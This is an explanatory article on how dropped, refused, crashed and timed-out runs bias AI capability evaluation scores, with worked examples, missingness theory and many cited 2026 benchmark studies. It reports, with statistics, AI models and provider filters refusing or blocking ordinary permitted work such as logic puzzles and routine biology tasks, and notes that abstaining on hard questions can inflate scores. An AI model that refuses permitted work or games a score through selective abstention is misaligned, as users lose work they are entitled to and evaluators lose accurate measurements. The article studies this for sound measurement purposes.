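# Dropped and failed runs in AI capability evaluations: testing for bias with missingness graphs

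## What happens to the runs that never produce a score?

An AI capability evaluation tests how well an AI model performs a set of tasks, such as answering graduate-level science questions or repairing software. The result is usually a single number, often the percentage of tasks solved, which people use to compare models. An evaluation involves hundreds or thousands of separate attempts, and some break off before anyone can grade them. How the evaluator handles those attempts can change the result by several points, and can change which of two models scores higher. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades as missing data. Some of their work uses missingness graphs, causal diagrams that include the reasons why data are absent, to establish when an incomplete record still supports a sound estimate.

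Before testing starts, the evaluator sets a protocol. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, defines the protocol in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as the full set of operational procedures: which tasks to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses.

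A run is one attempt by one model at one task under one condition. The condition consists of the prompt, the time limit, the memory limit and, for many current tests, the agent software. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model with access to tools, and the harness as the system that supplies those tools. The paper studies Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, and calls a run a "trial"; other evaluators call it a "sample" or "episode". Evaluators often repeat runs because a model may solve a task once and fail it the next time. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, prescribes five attempts at each of the 100 tasks in a test called GDP.pdf, so every model's score has a denominator of 500.

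The evaluation software logs each run's task, condition, exchange between model and tools, any error, and the score if there is one. This log can be incomplete. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), if the process stops without warning, the log lacks the runs still in progress. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, those runs can be recovered from a separate database for three days.

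### Refusals, crashes and timeouts

A refusal happens when the model writes that it will not do the task, or when a filter that the provider runs alongside the model blocks the request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its filters safety classifiers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a blocked request returns a normal response with a refusal code rather than an error, and the block can come before any output or partway through an answer. Harmless cybersecurity or life-science work can also trigger a block. One block can end the run of an agent that needs hundreds of requests to finish a task.

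A crash is a failure of the infrastructure around the model, such as a lost connection to the provider, a bug in the scoring code, or the failure of a container (the sealed-off computing environment an agent works in). Grading can also fail when a second model acts as the grader and returns a verdict that the software cannot read. It isn't always clear whether to attribute a crash to the infrastructure or the agent. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a lost cloud job as an infrastructure failure but counts it against the agent when a run exhausts its memory. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a less clear case, in which a simulator's vision service went offline, the agent answered that vision was down, and the grader marked the run as a failure.

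A timeout is a run that reaches its time limit. Limits on messages, tokens or cost work similarly. By then the agent has usually produced some work that the evaluator can grade. When Buchanan and colleagues graded timed-out runs, 11.8% of those graded passed. Inspect also grades runs that hit a limit, though UK AISI's *Setting Limits* warns that the grade is nearly always "incorrect".

### Drop, score zero or run again

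Evaluators commonly treat a lost run, meaning here a run that broke off for any of these reasons, in one of three ways. The first is to drop it from both the numerator and the denominator. The success rate of the remaining runs is the complete-case score. *Group of Skills*, a 2026 paper on agents that look up stored instructions, drops infrastructure failures but counts timeouts as failures. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four runs: one correct, one incorrect, one that hit a scoring error and one with an unreadable grader verdict. Inspect drops the last two and reports an accuracy of 0.5, one out of two. If the third run had instead crashed while the agent was working, and the evaluator had told the software to grade the unfinished work, a grade of "incorrect" would have made the accuracy one out of three.

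Giving these runs a score of zero keeps them in the denominator as failures. *SkillsBench* (2026), another test of agents with stored instructions, counts runs that ended in a runtime error as zero in its main results.

The remaining option is to run the task again. If the test setup decided a run's outcome, *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) replaces that run with a new one on a clean account. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times, reviews by hand whatever still fails, and withholds results that persistent failures have compromised. Liu and colleagues fix the replacement run in advance and use its result whatever it is, so nobody can pick the better of two. Rerunning carries a risk that UK AISI calls distribution shift. If a bug in an agent occurs only on certain inputs, those inputs get more attempts than the rest and may end up with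 a higher chance of success. UK AISI advises checking afterwards whether retried runs have significantly different results from the others.

The treatment of unscored runs varies, even within one project. The robot paper's first experiment counted 30 runs that ended in a connection error as failures, but the researchers then changed the rule and now rerun such cases and never count them. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, leaves unscored runs out of some analyses but counts them as unsuccessful in its paired comparison of harnesses. It publishes its evaluation coverage, the number of scored runs divided by the number of planned ones, so a reader can see how much this choice could affect the results. Inspect's defaults depend on why a run ended. A refused run goes to the scorer with whatever the agent had produced and typically gets zero, which UK AISI's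 *Fallbacks* describes as indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task. A crashed run gets no score and, if the evaluator has allowed the evaluation to continue past errors, is left out of the average.

### How the rule can decide the ranking

Suppose models A and B each make 200 runs on easy tasks and 200 on hard ones. If every run finished, both would succeed on 90% of the easy runs and 30% of the hard ones, so each has a true score of 60%. But A loses 10 easy runs and 100 hard ones, while B loses 10 of each. Within each difficulty level, the losses are unrelated to success, so the lost runs would have succeeded at the same rate as the rest.

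| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy runs: successes / scored / started | 171 / 190 / 200 | 171 / 190 / 200 |
| Hard runs: successes / scored / started | 30 / 100 / 200 | 57 / 190 / 200 |
| Score if the evaluator drops lost runs | 201/290 = 69.3% | 228/380 = 60.0% |
| Score if lost runs count as zero | 201/400 = 50.25% | 228/400 = 57.0% |
| Score if the two levels get equal weight | (90% + 30%)/2 = 60% | (90% + 30%)/2 = 60% |
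| True score | 60% | 60% |

A leads by nine points, trails by almost seven, or ties. Nothing about the models differs between the rows.

Dropping the lost runs overstates A's success rate, at 69.3%, because nearly two-thirds of the surviving runs are easy, compared with half of the original runs. Scoring the lost runs as zero understates it, because all 110 count as failures when 39 of them (9 easy, 30 hard) would have succeeded. Equal weighting works here because the losses have not changed the success rate within each level, and the weights restore the levels' original proportions. Rerunning every lost run until it yields a score would also give 60% on average, since the new runs would bring each level back to 200.

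### The size of the error

The gap between a complete-case score and the truth follows a simple identity. Let $m$ be the share of runs that the evaluator drops, $k$ the success rate of the kept runs, and $d$ the success rate that the dropped runs would have had. The true rate $t$ is the average of the two groups, each weighted by its size:

$$t = (1-m)\,k + m\,d$$

Subtracting this from $k$ gives the error of the complete-case score:

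$$k - t = m\,(k - d)$$

The error is the share of runs dropped, $m$, times the gap between the success rate of the kept runs, $k$, and the rate the dropped runs would have had, $d$. For A, $m$ is 110/400, or 27.5%, $k$ is 69.3% and $d$ is 39/110, or 35.5%, so the error is 9.3 points, the difference between 60% and 69.3%. For B, the kept and dropped runs both succeed at 60%, so the error is zero. It would still be zero if B lost half its runs in the same even proportions, although the score would be noisier. Losing only a small share of runs guarantees a small error, but even a small error may matter when two models are a point apart.

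Scoring zero amounts to setting $d$ to zero, and its error is $-m\,d$. That comes to −9.75 points for A and −3 for B.

In Accelerate Bench, a real example, agents try to speed up scientific programs in 32 tasks, and the score is the average share of running time saved. The identity holds for any average, not only for success rates. Anthropic's safety classifiers stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs. The model scores 59.4% if those three runs count as zero and 65.6% if they are excluded. Claude Code, the harness, would normally have passed a blocked request to another Claude model, but the researchers' gateway sent every request to the model under test, so the runs ended. Liu and colleagues therefore also calculated the score using Claude Sonnet 5.5's results on those three tasks, which gave 65.2%.

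Working backwards gives Sonnet an average of about 61% on those tasks. If Opus would have done equally well, dropping the three runs overstates its score by 3/32 of a four-point gap, or 0.4 points, and scoring them as zero understates it by almost six. Opus places second under every rule, but Sonnet, at 67.4%, leads it by 8.0 points if the three runs score zero and by 2.2 if they are dropped. Nobody observed what Opus would have scored on the three tasks, so Sonnet's results are used as a stand-in.

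The identity is hard to use in practice because the log gives $m$ and $k$ but never $d$. For a timeout, $d$ has no definite meaning until the evaluator has chosen a target quantity, which is the exact quantity the score should estimate. A run that needs 90 minutes is a failure if the target is success within an hour, but it may be a success if the target is success with ample time.

### Why the runs are missing

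$d$ cannot be obtained from the log, so any correction rests on an assumption about why runs go missing. The statistician Donald Rubin published the standard classification of such assumptions in 1976. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2019) restates it in terms of causes and illustrates it with a school survey of pupils' age, gender and obesity in which some obesity entries are blank.

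Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the losses are unrelated to any variable, recorded or not. In the school example, some pupils accidentally lose their questionnaires. In an evaluation, a faulty disk might erase one finished record in twenty, regardless of what the record contains. Real accidents rarely meet this condition. For example, if hard tasks take longer, a network outage that kills every run open at noon will remove a disproportionate share of the runs on hard tasks.

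Data are missing at random (MAR) when the losses are unrelated to the missing values once the fully recorded variables are held fixed. The name is misleading, as several statisticians have complained, because the losses may be far from random overall. If teenagers of a certain age rebel and refuse to report their weight, the missing weights are MAR as long as the school knows everyone's age and refusals do not depend on weight among pupils of the same age. In an evaluation, a provider's filter causes MAR losses if it reacts only to the subject of the task, for example by blocking a fifth of cybersecurity runs whether or not the model would have solved them. A's losses in the table are also MAR, but only if the log includes the difficulty level.

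Everything else is missing not at random (MNAR). For example, if obese pupils leave a question about their weight blank because they are embarrassed, the answer itself causes the gap. Similarly, a stuck agent may produce output until it runs out of memory and crashes, in which case failing runs go missing more often than successful ones. Self-censoring is the term for a value influencing whether it gets recorded. It can also remove successes. If a filter steps in only when the model has nearly finished a working software exploit, it removes runs that were about to succeed, and a complete-case score is then too low.

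A repair that works for MAR losses can fail badly for MNAR ones. Take model A again, with the same 10 easy and 100 hard runs lost, but suppose all 100 lost hard runs were going to fail. Then 60 of the 100 surviving hard runs succeed. Dropping the lost runs gives 231/290, or 79.7%. Equal weighting, which was exactly right before, gives 75%. Rerunning also gives about 75%, because failing reruns keep crashing at the same rate until an attempt produces a score. Scoring lost runs as zero, the worst rule for A in the table, gives 57.75%, which is the closest to the true 60%.

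The evaluator would also see nothing odd in those counts. A model that truly solved 60% of the hard tasks and lost half of its hard runs by chance would leave the same 60 successes among 100 surviving runs, and its true score would be 75%.

When some runs are missing, a score computed from the rest raises two separate questions, which Mohan and Pearl call recoverability and testability. The first is whether any method can estimate the true score consistently under a stated set of assumptions about why runs go missing. An estimate is consistent if its error shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate. The second is whether the recorded data could ever contradict those assumptions.

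## How many runs are lost, and do losses differ between models?

Losses range from almost no runs in an evaluation to nearly all of one model's runs. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 141 prompts to 19 models five times each and lost six of 13,395 runs to connection timeouts. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) gave 25 models 600 logic puzzles each, and a content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of its 600.

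Losing runs from only one model can change a ranking, even when a larger loss that affects all models equally might not, because equal errors cancel in a comparison. The evidence comes from individual cases, several of which researchers wrote up because something had gone wrong, so the rates below are probably higher than in a typical evaluation.

### Timeouts

The most detailed figures on timeouts come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of a set of 89 command-line tasks. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on it, each a model paired with a harness, and sorted the runs into passes, wrong answers, and timeouts. More than half of the failed runs were timeouts. The share was 68% under Claude Code and 18% under Gemini CLI, Google's harness. Each harness ran a different set of models, so this difference reflects the speed of the models as well as the speed of the harness. Timeouts were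 most common among the weakest agents. Four models running in Terminus-2, the benchmark's baseline harness, timed out more often than they gave a wrong answer.

The 11.8% of graded timeouts that passed presumably came from agents that had done the work and were still checking it when time ran out. Because this figure measures success within the limit, we can't tell from it how many of the other 88.2% needed only a little more time.

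To test the effect of time limits, Buchanan and colleagues raised them to as much as 32 times the original for some of the agents. An agent could still stop as soon as it finished. At the longest limit few timeouts remained, except with the small Qwen 3.5 models. The gaps between harnesses also shrank, because they had mostly reflected differences in speed rather than ability. With GPT 5.4, OpenAI's harness Codex had scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2 at the standard limit, and the extra time closed most of that gap. With GPT 5.4 mini, a gap of 30 points fell to 5.

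So the same model was losing many more winnable runs under Terminus-2 than under Codex, at least if the target quantity is success with ample time. Even at the longest limit, every agent left some tasks unsolved. The extended runs show how often an agent succeeds with more time, but because they were new runs, they can't show which of the original timed-out runs would have succeeded.

Limits on the number of requests have the same effect. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, an agent controlling a simulated arm could make 14 requests to its language model per task. With its starting instructions, it failed 57 of 99 runs on unfamiliar tasks, every time because it had run out of requests. With each of four sets of instructions that it had learned from experience, it ran out in 13 to 21 runs. The learned instructions were mostly about packing more actions into each request.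 When the researchers raised the limit to 20, successes with the starting instructions rose from 42 to 68, and the lead of three learned sets fell from 35–42 runs to 15–21.

The number of runs this agent lost depended largely on the request limit the evaluator chose. On a pilot set of 51 tasks, the agent solved 47 with no limit, 30 with a limit of 14 requests, and 20 with a limit of 10. The researchers chose 14 because that limit left room for improvement.

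Before sorting the Terminal-Bench runs, Buchanan and colleagues removed the roughly 27% that had ended in an infrastructure error, such as a provider interruption, a failed login, a crashed container or a timeout during setup. This is a sensible way to study how agents fail, but it means the figures of 68% and 18% describe only the remaining runs. The 27% also combines all agents, so a reader can't tell whether each agent lost a similar share of its runs or whether, for example, one lost 5% and another lost half.

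### Crashes and failed calls

Crashes look like the sort of accident that could strike any run. In practice they often depend on what the agent was doing.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described an experiment with memory and processor limits on the earlier Terminal-Bench 2.0. The company had noticed that its scores did not match the official leaderboard and that container errors were ending as many as 6% of its runs. Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed each container this amount but killed any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's hosting provider let containers exceed it temporarily.

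Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, with the same harness and tasks, under six setups. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of runs with strict limits, 2.1% with a ceiling at three times the recommended amount, and 0.5% with no ceiling. The score was 6 points higher with no ceiling than with strict limits, a larger gap than that between many adjacent entries on a leaderboard.

One task shows how such a crash can depend on the model's approach. It asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. If memory is tight, the container runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. Under the same memory limit, one model can therefore lose runs that another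 would not, because of the approach it prefers. That approach also affects whether the run would have succeeded, so it is a common cause of the crash and of the score the run would have received.

Anthropic thinks that most of the crashed runs would not have succeeded. Errors fell by 3.7 percentage points between strict limits and the threefold ceiling, but the score did not change by more than noise (p = 0.40). This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if 60% of the runs that no longer crashed had succeeded, the score would have risen by only about 2 points, and the experiment could easily have missed a rise of that size. Anthropic's observations of the runs are better evidence. It saw agents explore, hit the limit and stop without ever having been on the way to a solution.

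Above the threefold ceiling, however, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer errored had succeeded, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. The rest must have come from runs that would have finished but failed under the tighter ceiling, and that now succeeded because the agent could use large packages or memory-intensive tests. A memory limit therefore affects both which runs produce a score and what the score is.

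The size of the effect depends on the test. On SWE-bench, where agents repair real software, Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each with different amounts of memory. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, as expected for tasks that need less memory. Other Claude models showed effects in the same direction but of different sizes.

A crash can also be specific to a harness. Buchanan and colleagues describe an earlier repair of Terminal-Bench by Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. Claude Code crashed in the original containers because they lacked a system package called procps. Z.ai installed it, made some other repairs to the containers, and reported that these changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

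Sometimes a failed call does not appear as a loss. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small models in a simulated supply chain. Copies of one model ran all four companies in a chain and decided how much to order each period, for a total of 288 decisions per model. If a call failed, the software recorded an order of zero and logged a rule violation.

The models lost different numbers of calls, for different reasons:

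| Model | Failed calls, first round | Cause | Failed calls after changes | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22 of 288 | Answer cut off at 4,000 tokens | 7 of 288 | All 12,000 tokens spent on hidden reasoning |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8 of 288 | Limit on requests per minute | 1 of 288 | Answer in a broken format |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 288 | – | Not rerun | – |

Between the rounds, Amar raised the output cap from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens and slowed down the requests. This fixed Luna's original problem, which came from the test setup. It only partly fixed DeepSeek's, because the model still sometimes used up the whole cap without writing an answer. Amar doubts that an even larger cap would help.

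The silent failures reversed a ranking. In the first round, failed calls alone gave DeepSeek 22 rule violations and Luna 8, while GLM's 7 were all genuine. After Amar separated failed calls from decisions, DeepSeek and Luna had one violation each, and GLM went from the best record of the three to the worst.

However, lost calls did not explain Luna's erratic results in the games where a fire interrupted the supply, although Amar had at first blamed them. Luna had no failed calls in those games in either round, yet one measure of how much its orders fluctuated changed 17-fold between two runs of the same game. Lost runs that appear alongside a strange result may not have caused it.

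### Refusals on ordinary capability tests

The largest differences between models come from refusals, and they have become large on tests unrelated to safety. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compared four models on standard medical benchmarks. On the text benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 refused between 0.0% and 0.4% of questions. Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of MedQA (medical exam questions) and 20.0% of PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts). On PathVQA, which uses pathology images, it refused 71 of 171 questions, or 41.5%.

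On every benchmark where Fable 5 refused more than a negligible share of questions, it ranks last if refusals count as wrong and first if they are excluded. On MedQA, for example, it refused 222 of 1,273 questions, got 36 wrong and got 1,015 right. Its score is 79.7% if refusals count as wrong and 96.6% if they are excluded.

Agent evaluations also lose runs. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to predict how laboratory experiments would rank on a measured outcome, such as the yield of a reaction. It tested 13 configurations of model, harness and reasoning effort, once each on 100 public and 16 private tasks. Of the 1,300 public runs, 145 produced no score, and most of those came from two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both refused more often than they finished, mostly on tasks from chemistry, biology or medicine.

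A simple average over scored tasks then compares models on different sets of tasks. Using only the tasks that every configuration completed avoids this, but leaves 28 of the 116 tasks. The other eleven configurations have 94 tasks in common, so including two models that refuse a lot removes 66 tasks from the comparison. The 28 remaining tasks also contain less chemistry, biology and medicine than the full test. Tu and colleagues publish averages over all scored tasks and over the 28 shared ones, as well as a score adjusted for the tasks each configuration completed.

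Claude Fable 5.1's filter blocked almost all of Eisner's puzzles, although they are about things like shipping records and hotel guests, where one would expect filters to be less strict than in medicine or chemistry. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same company, answered all 600. Wording also affected refusals. Each puzzle came in several versions, and Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 that stated the problem in formal notation, compared with 56 of the other 480.

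Eisner scores models on how accurately they recover the hidden facts of each puzzle, using F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong facts and missed ones. The published score counts an unanswered puzzle as zero. Multiplying it by 600 and dividing by the number of answered puzzles gives the complete-case score:

| Model | Blocked by filter | Failed in transmission | Answered | F1, lost runs as zero | F1, lost runs dropped |
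|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 600 | 0.966 | 0.97 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 50 | 550 | 0.906 | 0.99 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 157 | 443 | 0.628 | 0.85 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 206 | 1 | 393 | 0.625 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 176 | 0 | 424 | 0.573 | 0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 585 | 1 | 14 | 0.023 | 0.99 |

GPT-6 Sol ranks first among the 25 models if lost runs count as zero. If lost runs are dropped, GPT-6 Astra ranks above Sol, and Fable 5.1 moves from last place to near the top with a score based on 14 puzzles. Eisner treats the scores of heavily filtered models as lower bounds.

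Astra's higher figure is also somewhat suspect, because its failed transmissions rose sharply at the hardest of the six difficulty levels, which makes its surviving runs easier on average than Sol's. Scoring failed runs as zero has the opposite problem of understating Astra's success. When the puzzle came without a stated question, Astra's success rate fell from 98% at the easiest level to 57% at the hardest. Some of that fall may be real, but some comes from requests that never returned an answer.

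Many evaluations lose far less. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of how well models generate scientific ideas, is missing 87 of 18,000 scores, or 0.48%. Of these, 27 were lost because the filter on one Anthropic model rejects three biomedical subfields. The affected models still have at least 351 of their 360 scores, so each lost at most 2.5%. Even if the lost scores differed from the rest by 20 points on average, a loss of that size would move a model's average by only half a point.

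Refusals can be rare overall but concentrated in a few languages. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on medical questions in nine languages and counted explicit refusals by four of the models, with 3,600 open-ended answers per model. Gemini-3-Flash refused none, o4-mini refused 0.03%, GPT-5.4 0.06% and GPT-4o 0.44%. Of GPT-4o's 16 refusals, 14 were in Swahili or Zulu, the two languages in which the tested models generally did worst. Even in Zulu, where GPT-4o refused 2% of questions, dropping the refusals would barely change its score.

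### What triggers a refusal

Benchmarks that measure refusals directly can show what refusals depend on. These benchmarks count refusals as results, though the same refusals would be lost runs in a capability test.

Weidener and colleagues wrote their 141 biology prompts in sets of three, each set presenting the same task at three risk levels. On identical prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Across all models, the refusal rate rose from 20.0% at the lowest risk level to 41.8% at the highest. Even at the lowest level, the Anthropic models' refusal rates ranged from 10.1% for one kind of task to 100% for another.

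Refusal rates can change abruptly between model versions. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each refused about a third of the lowest-risk prompts, while Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. An evaluator who compared Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 on similar material and dropped the refusals would score Opus 4.7 on far fewer tasks.

The system prompt, a general instruction that precedes the task, affects some models' refusal rates much more than others'. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on 36 of the tasks with five models. The Anthropic models' refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while the other models' rates varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points.

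This may be because the Anthropic refusals came mostly from a filter. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two sources of refusals. The study ran 16 pairings of model and harness three times on each of 107 tasks, of which 61 were routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 had a concealed hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and most pairings refused the routine tasks more often.

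Providers' filters caused most of these refusals. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined 4%. The filter acts first, so nobody can tell whether the model would also have declined the blocked tasks. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to judge whether a routine task was acceptable, rather than to do it, the filter still blocked 40%, but the model itself declined 20%.

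Wintermute and colleagues lost runs to technical failures as well as refusals. Of 5,136 runs, 4,627 produced a scorable verdict, and the other 509 produced nothing usable. Their pass rates exclude both refused runs and those that ended in an error.

Refusals can depend on what the correct answer is. In *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), models judged whether biological sequences should be flagged. They should have flagged 100 of the 200 items and passed the other 100. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a verdict on 29 of the items it should have flagged and 82 of those it should have passed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the numbers were 43 and 63. DeepSeek-v4-flash lost 65 of its 200 calls, split almost equally between the two groups.

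A larger run with 844 items gave similar results. Opus declined 368 of the 482 items it should have flagged (76%) and 24 of the other 362 (7%), while Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. Among the items it should have flagged, Opus flagged 28% if refusals are dropped and 83% if they count as flags. Ali and colleagues publish both figures and point out that refusing an item is not the same as recognising what it is. The same problem can arise outside biology, because many evaluations use a model as the grader. A grader that declines more often when the right verdict is "fail" would inflate the pass rate among the remaining items.

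### What loss rates can and cannot establish

Runs lost to refusals, timeouts and memory crashes in these evaluations are not missing completely at random (MCAR). If they were, the chance of losing a run would be the same for every task, and the rates above could differ only by luck. Luck can't explain the difference between 368 of 482 and 24 of 362, or why a filter blocks every puzzle in formal notation and about one in nine of the rest. Evaluators should have a good reason before assuming MCAR elsewhere.

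Models can lose different shares of their runs without their scores being biased. If a limit on requests per minute removed 3% of one model's runs at random and none of another's, both complete-case scores would still be right on average. Of these cases, Luna's rate-limited calls are probably the closest to missing completely at random (MCAR).

Accidental losses are rarely spread evenly, even when there are few of them. Weidener and colleagues checked the six runs they lost out of 13,395 and found nothing systematic, but all six were on two of the 141 prompts. Independent failures would almost never cluster like that, though a brief outage could cause it. Six runs are too few to change the results.

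We can't tell from these rates what the lost runs would have scored. Fable 5's refusals on MedQA provide about the best evidence available. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, refusing 222 and answering 36 incorrectly. The three other models all answered 215 of those 258 correctly, so at least 179 of the refused questions were ones that all three got right. Most of the refused questions were therefore not hard, and Fable 5 would probably have done well on them. But this is an inference from other models' answers, and it would be much less reliable for a task on which models disagree.

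Rerunning tasks under looser limits, as in the Terminal-Bench and Anthropic experiments, produces scores for tasks that had none. Those scores come from a different condition, though, and more time or memory can change how an agent approaches a task. An outside evaluator can't loosen a filter in the same way. The answered puzzles also can't represent the rest without further assumptions. Fable 5.1 answered only 14 of 600 puzzles, and although these include several of the hardest, the filter determined which ones they were.

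The same loss rates could also have different causes. A filter that blocks runs based only on a task's subject could block as many runs in every subject as a filter that stops runs close to success, but only the first would leave a fair sample of the runs in each subject.

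## When is a lost run a missing value, and when is it a result?

Suppose a model makes 100 runs with a one-hour limit. It succeeds in 50, gives a wrong answer in 20 and runs out of time in the other 30. If the target quantity is success within one hour, the timeouts are failures, not missing values, and the score is 50%. An evaluator who drops them wrongly reports 50 out of 70, or 71%.

If the target quantity is success with ample time, the outcomes of those 30 runs are unknown. The true score could be anywhere from 50%, if all of them would have failed, to 80%, if all would have succeeded. Both ways of scoring them now need to be justified, because counting them as zero assumes that extra time would not have helped any of them, and reporting 71% assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the runs that finished.

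Whether a run's score is missing therefore depends on the target quantity, and so does the missingness indicator R, which is 1 when the score is recorded and 0 when it is missing. A timed-out run with the same log entry has R = 1 under the one-hour target and R = 0 under the ample-time target. With GPT 5.4 at Terminal-Bench's standard time limit, the 20-point gap between Codex and Terminus-2 is a real difference for anyone who has to work within that limit, but most of it is error for someone who wants to know what the model can do with each harness.

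Under the ample-time target, a timed-out run is only partly missing, because we know from the log that it needed more than an hour. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The 70 finished runs count as results only if the agent would have worked the same way without the limit. An agent that knows about the limit may submit a hasty answer that it would otherwise have checked.

### Refusals and crashes

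How to treat a refusal usually depends on whether the evaluation is meant to measure usefulness as deployed or underlying ability. A refusal is a failure if the aim is to measure usefulness as deployed, meaning how often a person who gives this product this task gets a correct answer. Underlying ability is how often the model could solve the task if nothing stopped it, so a refusal leaves the outcome unknown and is a missing value. Claude Fable 5's score of 79.7% on the MedQA medical questions, with refusals counted as wrong, measures its usefulness on that test. Its score of 96.6% without the refused questions is a good estimate of its ability only if those questions were about as hard for it as the rest.

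Whether a crash is a result or a missing value also depends on its cause. If an agent fills its container's memory with packages it did not need, and the target is success within that amount of memory, the crash counts as a failure, just as a wrong answer would. If the host machine broke down for unrelated reasons, the outcome is missing under any sensible target, because the evaluation is not meant to measure the evaluator's hardware.

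The table applies this to three targets. "The limits" are the evaluator's limits on time and memory.

| What went wrong | Usefulness as deployed, within the limits | Ability within the limits | Ability with ample time and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run reached the time limit | Result | Result | Missing |
| The agent exhausted the memory | Result | Result | Missing |
| The provider's filter blocked a request | Result | Missing | Missing |
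| The model declined the task | Result | Missing | Missing |
| The provider had an outage | Result | Missing | Missing |
| The evaluator's host failed | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| The grader's verdict was unreadable | Missing | Missing | Missing |

A "result" here is usually a failure, but not always, since some agents have finished the work by the time they reach the limit.

Some cells are open to dispute. An outage would have affected a customer too, so it counts as a result for usefulness as deployed. But evaluators send thousands of requests in a short time and can hit limits that an ordinary customer would never reach. I would not count failures caused by those limits as results.

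The row for a model that declines is also debatable. A filter is separate software that the provider could switch off without changing the model, but the model's own refusals come from its training. An evaluator who wants to know what the released model can do, rather than a retrained version, could reasonably count these refusals as results.

### Count the event, or ask what would have happened without it

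Clinical trials have a similar problem. Before the final measurement, a patient may stop taking the drug because of side effects or switch to another drug. E9(R1), a 2019 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, calls these intercurrent events. Under the guideline, trial designers decide what each kind of event means for their question before choosing a method of analysis. The guideline uses "missing data" only for values that would be meaningful for that question but were not collected.

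Two of the several strategies in the guideline correspond to the choice in the table. The composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome, so a patient who stops taking the drug counts as a treatment failure. Under the hypothetical strategy, the outcome of interest is the one the patient would have had if the event had not happened.

The case for counting the event is that the score then describes what happened. Anyone can calculate it from the log without guessing, every model has the same denominator, and no model can raise its score by declining hard tasks. It is also the relevant number for someone choosing a product, because a model that could answer but doesn't is no help to them.

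However, such a score mixes ability with other things, such as the provider's current filter settings. If the provider loosens the filter, the score rises even though the model's ability has not changed. This is most harmful when the test is meant to find out whether a model has a dangerous capability, because a refusal does not show that the model is incapable, and a user may find a prompt that gets past it.

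The argument for the hypothetical is that many evaluations are meant to measure ability, and a zero on a task the model never attempted is not evidence about ability. However, the hypothetical requires an assumption that may be impossible to check from the log. It also has to be specific. For example, GPT-5.5 might have declined some of the biology tasks that its filter blocked in the study by Wintermute and colleagues, even if the filter had been off. "Without the filter" and "without any refusal" are therefore different targets, and an estimate for one may be a poor estimate for the other.

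Another of the guideline's strategies, treatment policy, uses the final outcome regardless of what happened along the way. It suits products that pass a blocked request to a second model. If Claude Opus 5.5's blocked requests normally go to Claude Sonnet 5.5, its Accelerate Bench score with Sonnet's results filled in is the better measure of its usefulness as deployed. Scoring the blocked runs as zero would understate what the customer gets.

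### The rules that evaluators use

Published evaluations seldom describe their rules in these terms, but a rule for lost runs usually implies a target.

Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the strictest rule in *JMed48k*, a test built from Japan's licensing exams for 11 healthcare professions. They put 12,484 questions to 21 models and marked as incorrect every refusal, technical error, missing output and answer that their software could not read. They did this to keep the denominators the same for all models and to prevent a model from improving its apparent accuracy by abstaining on difficult questions. They add that a licensing exam measures correct answers, not the skill of knowing when to abstain.

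That is a good argument for counting refusals, but a weaker one for counting technical errors, which include provider timeouts and failures of the researchers' own model server, because a model does not abstain when a server fails. The rule did little harm if such errors were rare and evenly spread.

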